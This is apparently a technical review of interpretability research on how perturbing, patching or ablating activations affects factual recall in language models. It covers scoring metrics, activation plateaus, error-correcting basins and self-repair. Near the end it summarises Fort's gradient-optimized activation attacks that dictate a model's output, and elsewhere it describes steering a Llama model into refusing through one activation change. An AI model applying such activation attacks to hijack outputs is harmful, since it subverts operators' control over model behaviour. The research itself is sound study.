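Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim usually rotate the residual stream in layer 2 and measure how far the stream moves in the second-to-last layer. They record the angle at which this response crosses a threshold. At first they used one threshold for all directions, but the response never reached it for some directions and crossed it almost immediately for others. With one of their measures, the most responsive direction was about 70 times as responsive as the least. They therefore set the threshold separately for each pair of directions. They also used random directions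 as controls, because a model's response to a perturbation along a meaningful direction is informative only when compared with its response to an arbitrary perturbation of the same size.

### Small changes can still be unnatural

The size of a perturbation can also be compared with the distance between naturally occurring activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found a mean distance of 81.59 between the activations of two real tokens in layer 6 of GPT-2 small. A perturbation of length 8 is about a tenth of that.

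Perturbing an activation can produce one that no text would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a example in which each activation is a pair of numbers and the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but replacing the second number of the first pair with that of the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though each number is ordinary by itself. They showed that several common interventions push activations off the natural distribution in practice. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that the model never uses on real text.

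Distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether an intervention produced the expected answer through the model's usual mechanism or through a normally inactive pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so Liu and Chen could tell exactly which interventions depended on them. They then tested whether distance measures could identify the interventions that produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two common measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns and at most 0.62 on the other task. On the pronoun task, the misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

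Liu and Chen had more success when they held each neuron in the later layers within its natural range and checked whether the answer stayed the same. This test scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway had pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual. A changed answer after a small perturbation therefore doesn't prove that the model's normal recall is fragile.

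### Scoring the effect

Different scores can disagree about the same perturbation. Suppose a model chooses among only three tokens after "The capital of France is". In one run, a researcher patches in a component's output from "The capital of Poland is". In another, a perturbation adds 2 to the logit of "Paris". The numbers are invented:

| | Original run | Patched run | Run with "Paris" raised |
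|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Logit of "a" | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Logit of "Warsaw" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.604 | 0.405 | 0.918 |
| Probability of "a" | 0.366 | 0.495 | 0.075 |
| Probability of "Warsaw" | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.006 |

On the Poland prompt itself, let the logits be 0.0 for "Paris", 2.5 for "a" and 3.0 for "Warsaw". The two perturbations then get these scores:

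| Score | Patched run | Run with "Paris" raised |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | yes, to "a" | no |
| Change in the logit of "Paris" | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| Lead of "Paris" over its strongest rival (originally 0.5) | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| Logit difference, "Paris" minus "Warsaw" (originally 3.0) | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Recovery score | 0.73 | 1.33 |
| KL divergence | 0.094 | 0.373 |
| Total variation | 0.199 | 0.315 |

The flip rate is the share of perturbations that change the leading token, here one out of two. It does not show how close the other runs came to flipping. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that such all-or-nothing measures can attribute the whole effect to one component among many, just because it pushed the model over the threshold. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports the share of flipped predictions but prefers the fractional drop in a logit difference for measuring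 how well a patch worked. In a study of fragility, though, the flip is the event of interest, so it is best to report both measures.

A change in one logit is hard to interpret by itself, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. Jeong's largest effect on the base Gemma model, from zeroing MLP block 20, was a logit change of −0.91, yet the probability of the leading token rose from 20.7% to 24.7%. If the −0.91 refers to that token, the other tokens' logits must have fallen even more overall. By the same reading, a perturbation that raised the leading token's logit by 0.042 could cause a flip only if another token's logit rose by more than 0.042 plus the original margin.

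Logit difference avoids this problem by comparing two chosen tokens. It cancels out anything that affects both equally, such as a component that raises the scores of all cities. But its usefulness depends on which rival token is chosen. In the patched run, "Paris" still leads "Warsaw" by a wide margin, so the logit difference doesn't show that "a" has overtaken both. When a researcher patches a component into a corrupted run, general damage can also look like recovery, because it weakens the wrong answer that was leading.

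The recovery score places a logit difference on a scale from the corrupted run to the clean one. In the form that Zhang and Nanda use, it is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where LD is the logit difference. The patched run gets (1.4 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0), or 0.73, so it has lost 27% of the distance between the two prompts. *reward-lens* divides by the original difference alone, so that 1 means the preference has disappeared. Applied to the same run, this gives a loss of 53%. Published percentages are therefore comparable only if they share a denominator.

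Two other scores compare the whole distribution before and after the perturbation. If $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the new one, they are

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

KL divergence has no upper limit and weights each token by its original probability. Total variation lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much probability has moved from some tokens to others; a flip is possible only if enough has moved. Neither measure shows whether the change helped or hurt the right answer. In the example, KL divergence is about four times as large for the run that made "Paris" more secure as for the run that flipped. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* mainly uses the distance between later activations, because plots of KL divergence tend to hide ranges over which a model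 hardly responds.

Changes in probability are easy to understand, but their size depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. In their test on GPT-2 small, corrupting the prompt had already cut the right answer's probability to an average of 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. As a result, probability detected only one of two known harmful heads, while logit difference detected both.

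### Noise and token replacement in GPT-2 XL

The choice of perturbation also affected results in early research on factual recall. When Zhang and Nanda traced facts through GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was much higher with noise than with token replacement. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five MLP blocks at a time, and the gap appeared whether they scored the results by probability or by logit difference. The model completed only 49.0% of the prompts correctly, so the averages included many facts it did not reliably recall.

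Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in GPT-2 small, using the task about names. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When one name in the prompt was swapped for another, these heads worked in the same way but attended to the other name. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the heads that guide these copying heads. This recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (a score of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49).

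The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the name. But it was as strong as in the original causal tracing, so this is evidence only about large noise. Noise does not always exaggerate the peak, since token replacement gave a sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. The two methods also test different things, because token replacement changes the prompt, whereas noise in the token vectors creates an input that no prompt could produce.

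### A robustness score based on temperature

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) proposed the Factual Robustness Score, which combines two measurements and requires no access to activations.

The first measure is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It is calculated over the ten most probable tokens, as $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_{10} p_i$, and averaged over the tokens of the answer. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when ten tokens share it equally.

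The second is the breaking temperature. Temperature is a number $t$ that divides every logit before softmax, so higher values make random sampling more varied. For each question, Fastowski and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and drew ten answers at each step. The breaking temperature $t_b$ is the first at which fewer than half of the answers were correct. The score is then

$$f = (1 - H)^d (t_b + 1) - \frac{H}{t_b + 1}, \qquad \text{FRS} = \frac{f + 1}{f + 2}$$

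where a larger $d$ penalizes uncertainty more heavily. With $d = 1$, an entropy of 0.2 and a breaking temperature of 1, $f$ is 1.5 and the score is 0.71.

They tested five instruction-tuned models on three sets of questions, SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. For each model and dataset, they used 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. The average scores with $d = 1$ were:

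| Model | Factual Robustness Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.761 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.812 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.855 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.923 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.935 |

Larger models scored higher within each family, but the smaller Qwen model beat the larger Llama one. Numeric answers tended to be the most robust, and names of people the least. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that this is because names usually take more tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

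Answers that had not broken by temperature 2 scored 1, and the highest possible score for the rest was 0.8, which required zero entropy and a breaking temperature of 2. Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 0.935, so at least two thirds of its answers must not have broken at any temperature. Differences between the stronger models mostly reflect how many of their answers never broke.

As a measure of resistance to internal change, the score has a more basic problem. Temperature acts on the logits after the network has finished its computation, and it never changes their order. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

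$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/t}$$

so whichever token has the higher logit stays ahead at every positive temperature. Greedy decoding would give the same answer throughout. An answer breaks only because random sampling picks lower-ranked tokens more often.

The score can therefore rank facts in the opposite order from their margins. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 51% and its only rival, "Lyon", has 49%. The margin is 0.04, so a tiny perturbation could flip the answer. But with only one rival, "Paris" keeps more than half of the probability at every temperature, so with enough samples it would never break and would score 1. Now suppose "Paris" has 40% and 6,000 other tokens have 0.01% each. The margin is 8.3, so a flip is very unlikely, yet "Paris" breaks at temperature 1 and can score at most 0.75.

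The Factual Robustness Score helps predict how often a model will answer incorrectly when it samples at random. It measures the spread of the output distribution. A very concentrated distribution implies a large margin, but otherwise the score provides little evidence about internal fragility. The study included no base models, so its scores also cannot show what instruction tuning does.

### What a sound test requires

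A test of factual fragility should use many facts, and only ones that every model in the comparison recalls correctly before perturbation. Fastowski and colleagues instead selected questions separately for each model, so a stronger model could be tested on harder questions than a weaker one. The number of facts matters more than the number of perturbations, because 24 perturbations of one prompt still test only one fact.

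The prompts must also match. If a base model completes a bare sentence while its tuned version answers a question inside a chat template, a difference in flip rates could come from the prompt format. One solution is to test both models with both formats. Each fact should also appear in several wordings.

A study that compares models should apply perturbations of the same relative size at comparable layers, and test a range of sizes to find where each model begins to fail. With zeroing and mean replacement, the researcher can't choose the size of the perturbation but should at least report it. Perturbations of the same size in random directions show whether a model is sensitive to one particular change or to any change of that size.

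Control prompts that don't depend on a stored fact can distinguish damage to recall from general damage to the model. A common phrase with an obvious last word would work, provided its margin is similar to those of the facts. If noise changes the model's completion of the phrase as often as it changes its answer for the capital of France, the problem isn't specific to factual recall. The easy questions that Fornasiere and colleagues asked served a related purpose by showing how much noise each model could take before it stopped functioning normally.

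A study should report the margin before and after each perturbation, because a model with more flips may have started with smaller margins. It should also report the new top token, which could be a wrong answer such as "Lyon" or just a line break. Very small changes also need to be checked against rounding error. Kadu and colleagues measured this error by repeating each run in reverse order with a different batch size. They left their comparison with a set of control heads unresolved because 157 of the 268 effects in those heads were less than ten times as large as the rounding error.

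## How later layers absorb or amplify a perturbation

Every layer above a perturbation receives an altered input, so its own output changes as well. Let $x$ be the residual stream as it enters a layer, $F(x)$ the vector that the layer adds, and $\delta$ the perturbation. After that layer, the perturbed run differs from the clean run by

$$\delta' = \delta + [F(x + \delta) - F(x)]$$

The perturbation shrinks if the layer's response (the part in brackets) points against it, and grows if the response points the same way. Small responses compound across layers, so a perturbation that loses 10% of its length in every layer has 8% left after 24 layers, while one that gains 5% per layer more than triples. A perturbation can also lose influence without any response, because the residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer and the same $\delta$ becomes a smaller share of it.

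### Activation plateaus and stable regions

In GPT-2 small, a random perturbation can be large before the output changes much. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early-layer activations from web text in random directions. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves an activation by 68% of its own length. Such a range is called an activation plateau. Random activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel warned that the explanation could be trivial, since GPT-2 may behave oddly on activations that no text produces.

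In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts at the last position after the first layer. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". They replaced $A$ with $A + \alpha(B - A)$ and measured how far the final residual stream moved as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. In Qwen2-0.5B, it hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. They concluded that $A$ and $B$ lie in different stable regions. Small changes to an activation have little effect on the output within a region and a large effect at its boundary.

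A second pair, "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave an almost straight line, which they took to mean that both activations lie in the same region. However, they scaled each curve to its own total change, so a straight line shows only that the output changed steadily, and the change could still have been large.

Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The jump became steeper with training and was steeper in larger models. In OLMo-1B the steepening leveled off earlier than in OLMo-7B. They saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. This exception matters here because the answer that flipped in Jeong's study came from a Gemma model. It may not hold for every Gemma model or every test, since Ferreira da Silva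 and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

A steeper boundary makes recall more robust for activations well inside a region and more fragile for those near the edge. It also makes failures harder to anticipate, because a perturbation just below the critical size may barely change the output.

### How a stack of layers builds a plateau

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) recorded the same kind of curve at every layer of GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer made the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper. The number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

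An invented example shows how one simple rule can both absorb and amplify. Let $t$ be the position of an activation on the line from A (0) to B (1), and suppose that every layer moves it to $3t^2 - 2t^3$, which is a little closer to the nearer end:

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.104 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.005 |
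| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.263 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.611 | 0.737 |

Whether later layers absorb or amplify a perturbation depends on its starting point. A perturbation from 0.20 to 0.30 almost disappears within four layers, but one of the same size from 0.45 to 0.55 grows to nearly five times its original size in the same layers.

To find out which blocks cause the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their average over the whole line, so that they could not respond to the perturbation. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus. The MLP blocks were also most sensitive to their input at exactly the point where the output jumped. Plateaus still appeared in a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalization, so they do not depend on it.

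These experiments perturbed only the last token's activation. In "The capital of France is", the answer depends on "France", which comes earlier, so a change to its activation can affect the answer only through attention. Attention can in principle also produce plateaus, because softmax keeps a head's attention nearly constant until one score overtakes another. If the perturbation is in a late layer, few MLP blocks remain to correct it.

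### Basins around natural activations

The most recent work, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), describes the same phenomenon in the current models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The researchers passed circles of activations through several layers of each model. Each circle was centered on zero and ran through an activation from real text. Near that activation, a small step along the circle changed the output relatively little. Small steps changed the output most about 90 degrees away. They call the areas where the output changes relatively little "basins."

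Circles through two natural activations usually crossed a barrier between two basins. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones tended to share a single basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits an earlier result. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* found no plateaus around artificial activations built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active features.

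Artificial activations also became more natural as they passed through the network. At many layers they shrank where natural activations would have grown, but after further layers their growth approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues see this as error correction spread over many layers. To isolate the MLP blocks, they ran some of their tests with all the preceding text removed except a start marker. But a model can't recall the capital of France in such a test, because it has no access to the rest of the prompt.

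They also pushed activations from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they moved the activation at the first token of the model's response to "Why is the sky blue?" into the basin typical of refusals. Changing that one activation was enough to make the model refuse to answer. However, the change was fairly strong, and it replaced a factual answer with a refusal rather than with a wrong fact.

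In another experiment, Finlayson and colleagues added a vector to activations from English text so that Llama 3.1 8B would continue in Chinese. With a single strength tuned in advance, the top token was Chinese 74.8% of the time on web text. When they chose the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed in the neighboring basin, the figure rose to 77.9%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the basins affect the output. Whether "Paris" and "Lyon" have separate basins is unknown. They expect very similar activations to behave in a more complicated way.

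### Error correction that favors some directions

A plateau may extend farther in some directions than in others. According to the common superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than their activations have dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with many others. Each active feature therefore interferes slightly with the others. To compute reliably, a network would have to suppress this interference while preserving the features, so it should respond more strongly to a perturbation along one feature's direction than to one that mixes several features.

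Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, Yi and Aya families. They rotated the activation in layer 2 toward one direction, toward another, and toward mixtures of the two. The plateau-breaking angle is the rotation at which the median response over 30 five-token pieces of web text crosses a threshold. They set this threshold at half the maximum response that the weaker of the two directions could produce.

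The main candidates for feature directions came from contrasting prompts. The gender direction, for example, is the average difference between activations on sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33 such directions, covering ten natural languages, nine programming languages, and concepts such as wealth, sentiment and tense.

Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles for two pure directions, and $\alpha(\varphi)$ the angle for a mixture, where $\varphi$ runs from 0 (only the first direction) to 90 degrees (only the second). Each mixture then gives a point with the coordinates

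$$x = \cos\varphi \, \frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_1}, \qquad y = \sin\varphi \, \frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_2}$$

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the curve $x^p + y^p = 1$ to these points. This is a superellipse. With $p = 2$ it is a circle in these coordinates, and as $p$ grows it approaches a square. If both pure directions break the plateau at the same angle $\alpha_1$, an even mixture breaks it when

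$$\sin\alpha = 2^{1/2 - 1/p} \sin\alpha_1$$

For pure directions that break the plateau at 30 degrees, this gives:

| Exponent $p$ | Angle at which an even mixture breaks the plateau |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 31.5° |
| 3 | 34.1° |
| Infinite | 45.0° |

An exponent above 2 means that the model tolerates a mixture better than either direction by itself. The fitted exponents in Gemma-2-9B were:

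| Type of direction | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Most active sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Optimized for a large response | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Directions of greatest variance | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

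The result for contrasting prompts held in all six models. It also held with perturbations to later layers, with other thresholds, and with the effect measured on the output probabilities. Gradually rotating the directions from contrasting prompts toward random ones lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The value 2 is a natural dividing line because a model with $p = 2$ could give special treatment to at most as many directions as its activations have dimensions, and superposition requires more. But the measured effect is modest, since with an exponent of 2.3 an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction.

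The true exponent could be higher than measured if the candidate directions only approximate the model's real features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that plateaus could be learned robustness unrelated to superposition, or could arise because layers move unusual activations back toward natural ones. In preliminary tests, directions chosen for a high exponent did not otherwise behave like features, so an exponent above 2 does not prove that a direction is a feature.

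Earlier evidence that models are especially sensitive to meaningful directions was weaker than it first seemed. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 small responded sooner when they moved an activation toward another real activation than toward a random one. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* later showed that this method subtracts part of the original activation, and that the subtraction accounted for much of the response. Without that subtraction, real directions and suitably matched random ones had almost the same effect. Completely random directions had the least effect of those compared, so completely random noise is a milder test of factual recall than removing information the model is using.

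### A perturbation can fade after doing its work

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "trumpets" to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for one sentence in a list, then compared the residual stream with that of a clean run. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two returned toward 1 and the component along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially, a pattern they describe as recovery.

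In one experiment, a vector added to one of five sentences at layer 2 faded at its original position while its effect on the model's answer grew. The model was asked which sentence had received the vector. A provisional answer read from the final position of the prompt was correct 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% by chance. All 32 attention heads in layer 3 attended more strongly to the perturbed sentence.

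In factual recall, attention heads move information about the subject to the final position. In a prompt such as "The capital of France is", a perturbation at "France" could distort the information these heads extract. The perturbation could then decay, leaving a nearly normal activation at "France" but a wrong answer at "is". Measurements of decay should therefore include the final position.

Injections in late layers had little effect on the model's ability to find the sentence. Hahami and colleagues attribute this partly to recovery and partly to the lack of remaining layers. The second reason is more convincing, since a late perturbation also has fewer layers in which to fade. They also used the same vector lengths at every layer, which complicates the comparison because the residual stream grows with depth, so a vector of a given length is usually a smaller relative change in a later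 layer.

In one control test, they asked factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" while injecting the same vectors. Injection at the highest strength in layer 0 raised the logit of "YES" relative to that of "NO" by 3.22 on these questions, and by 3.19 when they asked whether the model had detected an injected thought. The vectors had created a general bias toward "YES", which could change the answer to a factual question without affecting the stored fact. Averaged over all strengths, injections from layer 8 onward shifted the answers slightly toward "NO".

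A perturbation may also change the output only after the next token. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion weights. Guda set aside the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to the model's predicted token, then ranked the remaining directions by how much activations varied along them from prompt to prompt. Disturbing the most variable directions changed the output immediately and often altered how the model framed the task. Disturbing the next most variable group changed the output only several tokens later and left the framing intact. The remaining directions, by far the largest group, were also necessary for generation, although each was only weakly aligned with the next token.

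A perturbation could therefore leave "Charles" as the top-ranked first token of a multi-token answer such as "Charles Darwin" and still change the surname. Guda also found that instruction tuning sharpened the organization of the most variable directions without increasing their number. This finding compares the models' geometry and does not show whether factual recall is more robust to perturbation in tuned models.

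### Self-repair after a component is removed

Self-repair is the best-documented form of absorption in factual recall. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention or MLP block at the final position with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each remaining block added directly to the logit of the original top token.

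When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention block, a later attention block often contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. In one example, disabling attention in layer 18 strengthened the contribution of attention in layer 20. Late MLP blocks normally lowered the logit of the top token, much as the last layer did in the study by Lv and colleagues, but they lowered it less when an attention block that supported the token was disabled.

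The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Suppose an attention block adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball", which leads by 1.5. If nothing else changed, removing the block would put "baseball" 0.5 behind. With 70% of the loss restored, its logit falls by only 0.6, so it still leads by 0.9 if its rivals' logits stay the same. McGrath and colleagues measured the top token's logit relative to the average of all tokens, not its lead over the runner-up, so we cannot tell from the 70% figure how many answers would have changed.

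The model had no dropout during training, so practice at working with missing parts can't explain the repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a less orderly picture when they disabled single attention heads on ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to it. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed some repair on average, but it was rarely complete. For the same head, it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the correct token's logit was higher without the head than with it.

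Part of the repair came from the normalization just before the unembedding, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so everything that remains counts for slightly more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, then with all other components held fixed,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

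If the logit is 15, the head added 0.5, and the divisor ratio is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure a rough indication.

Repair by rescaling does little to prevent a flip in the model's answer. It multiplies the logits of all tokens by essentially the same factor, so it can't return a token to first place once another has overtaken it. A study that reports only the logit of the right answer could therefore overstate how well rescaling protects that answer.

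The choice of ablation also matters. Rushing and Nanda measured the rescaling for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head mattered most. Setting the head's output to zero amplified the remaining logits every time, and replacing it with the head's output on other text did so in about 91% of cases. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token. Some apparent self-repair may therefore be a side effect of putting the model into an unnatural state.

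Individual neurons also contributed to the repair by suppressing the correct token less after the head was removed. These neurons varied by prompt. For one head, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested. The amount of repair may therefore differ considerably between two facts, or between two wordings of the same fact.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that many layers work by improving a running guess. On this view, if an early head fails to supply a piece of information, a later head with a similar function supplies it because it is still missing. They also point out cases that do not fit, including heads with basic functions that nothing seems to replace.

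### Random and optimized perturbations

A random perturbation with $n$ entries typically has only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along any direction chosen in advance. Activations in Pythia-1.4B have 2,048 entries, so the share is about 2.2%. A random perturbation therefore has to be about 45 times as long as one aimed along that direction to move the activation equally far along it.

Optimization can find directions in which a perturbation controls the model's output. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) started with a prompt of random tokens and chose another random sequence as the target output. Fort then used gradients to optimize a vector until adding it to the activations of the first few tokens made greedy decoding produce the target. In Pythia-1.4B, changing the activation of a single token could dictate about 120 output tokens with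 a 50% success rate.

The number of tokens under control, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number of activations that Fort changed, $a$:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$ was larger in models with wider activations. In the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, determining one output token took between 15 and 24 dimensions of an activation. Changing the prompt was far less effective. In the smallest Pythia model, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token, whereas changing the activation of one input token could control about 24 output tokens.

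Fort's experiments show how much output a well-chosen perturbation can control, but not the smallest perturbation that would flip a fact. Fort set no limit on the perturbation's size, and forcing a model to produce 120 arbitrary tokens is much harder than making it prefer "Lyon" to "Paris".

### Average stability and worst-case fragility

A model's recall of a fact can be stable under typical perturbations but fragile under the worst one of the same size. Plateaus, basins and self-repair describe how a model responds to particular kinds of change, and none guarantees that every small change is harmless. A thousand random perturbations might all leave the answer unchanged and still miss a direction in which a small perturbation changes it.

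The relevant result depends on the source of the perturbation. Rounding errors are not aimed at a particular answer, so tests with very small random noise are the closer comparison. Someone who can alter activations deliberately can search for the worst direction. Ablating a component falls between the two because the change is not optimized but does remove information the model may have been using.

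The evidence on factual recall is still indirect. Only McGrath and colleagues tested factual recall systematically, and they replaced the outputs of whole blocks instead of making small changes. Hahami and colleagues used factual questions as a control, in one tuned model. The studies of plateaus, basins and error correction used ordinary text or short requests, and Fort used random tokens. Only Guda compared base models with tuned ones, and that comparison concerned geometry.

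Comparing models using random noise could easily miss a real effect of instruction tuning. Suppose a base model changes its answer when an activation with 2,048 entries moves by 10% of its length in one particular direction, and tuning reduces this distance to 5%. A random perturbation as long as the activation itself would typically move it only about 2.2% of its length in that direction. Unless the noise had some other effect, it would usually change neither model's answer, even though the tuned model needs an aimed perturbation only half as large as the base model does.

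## When the leading answer loses its lead

Whether a perturbation changes the model's answer depends on the original logits and on how far each one has moved after the perturbation passes through the layers.

### The condition for a flip

Let $z_v$ be the original logit of token $v$, let $L$ be the leading token, and let $\Delta_v$ be the change that the perturbation makes to the logit of $v$. Token $v$ overtakes the leader when

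$$z_v + \Delta_v > z_L + \Delta_L$$

Moving the changes to one side and the original logits to the other gives

$$\Delta_v - \Delta_L > z_L - z_v$$

The left side is how much $v$ gains on the leader, and the right side is the original gap between them. The answer changes if at least one token satisfies the inequality. Otherwise it stays the same, except in an exact tie, where the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties.

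In this invented example, a perturbation raises the logit of the correct answer and the answer still flips:

| Token | Original logit | Change | New logit | Gain on "Paris" | Original gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 4.0 | +0.2 | 4.2 | | |
| "Lyon" | 3.7 | +0.3 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "a" | 3.2 | +1.1 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The logit of "Paris" goes up, but its probability falls from 46% to 34% because the logits of the other two tokens rise more. The token "a", which started in third place, becomes the most likely answer, while the original runner-up, "Lyon", stays below "Paris" throughout.

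The condition also implies that if no logit moves by more than $c$, an answer with a margin above $2c$ keeps its lead, because no token can gain more than $2c$ on it. For example, if the margin is 0.3, a perturbation that moves every logit by less than 0.15 cannot change the answer. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* notes that this guarantee is conservative in practice, because the largest logit changes rarely occur in the top two tokens.

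### Why near-ties matter so much

The same reasoning predicts how many answers will flip across a large set. Suppose a perturbation shifts the margin at each position by an amount $d$, sometimes widening it and sometimes narrowing it. Only positions with a margin below $d$ can flip. If margins are spread evenly near zero, with a density of $\rho$ (the share of positions per unit of margin), that is a share of $\rho d$. Only shifts that narrow the margin matter, and if those are half of the total, then

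$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho \, \overline{|d|}}{2}$$

where $\overline{|d|}$ is the average size of the shift. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derived this estimate and tested it on compressed models. At positions with small margins, 50.4% of the shifts narrowed the gap in the typical compressed copy, so the assumption of one half holds well. The measured flip rates were 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted ones, depending on the text.

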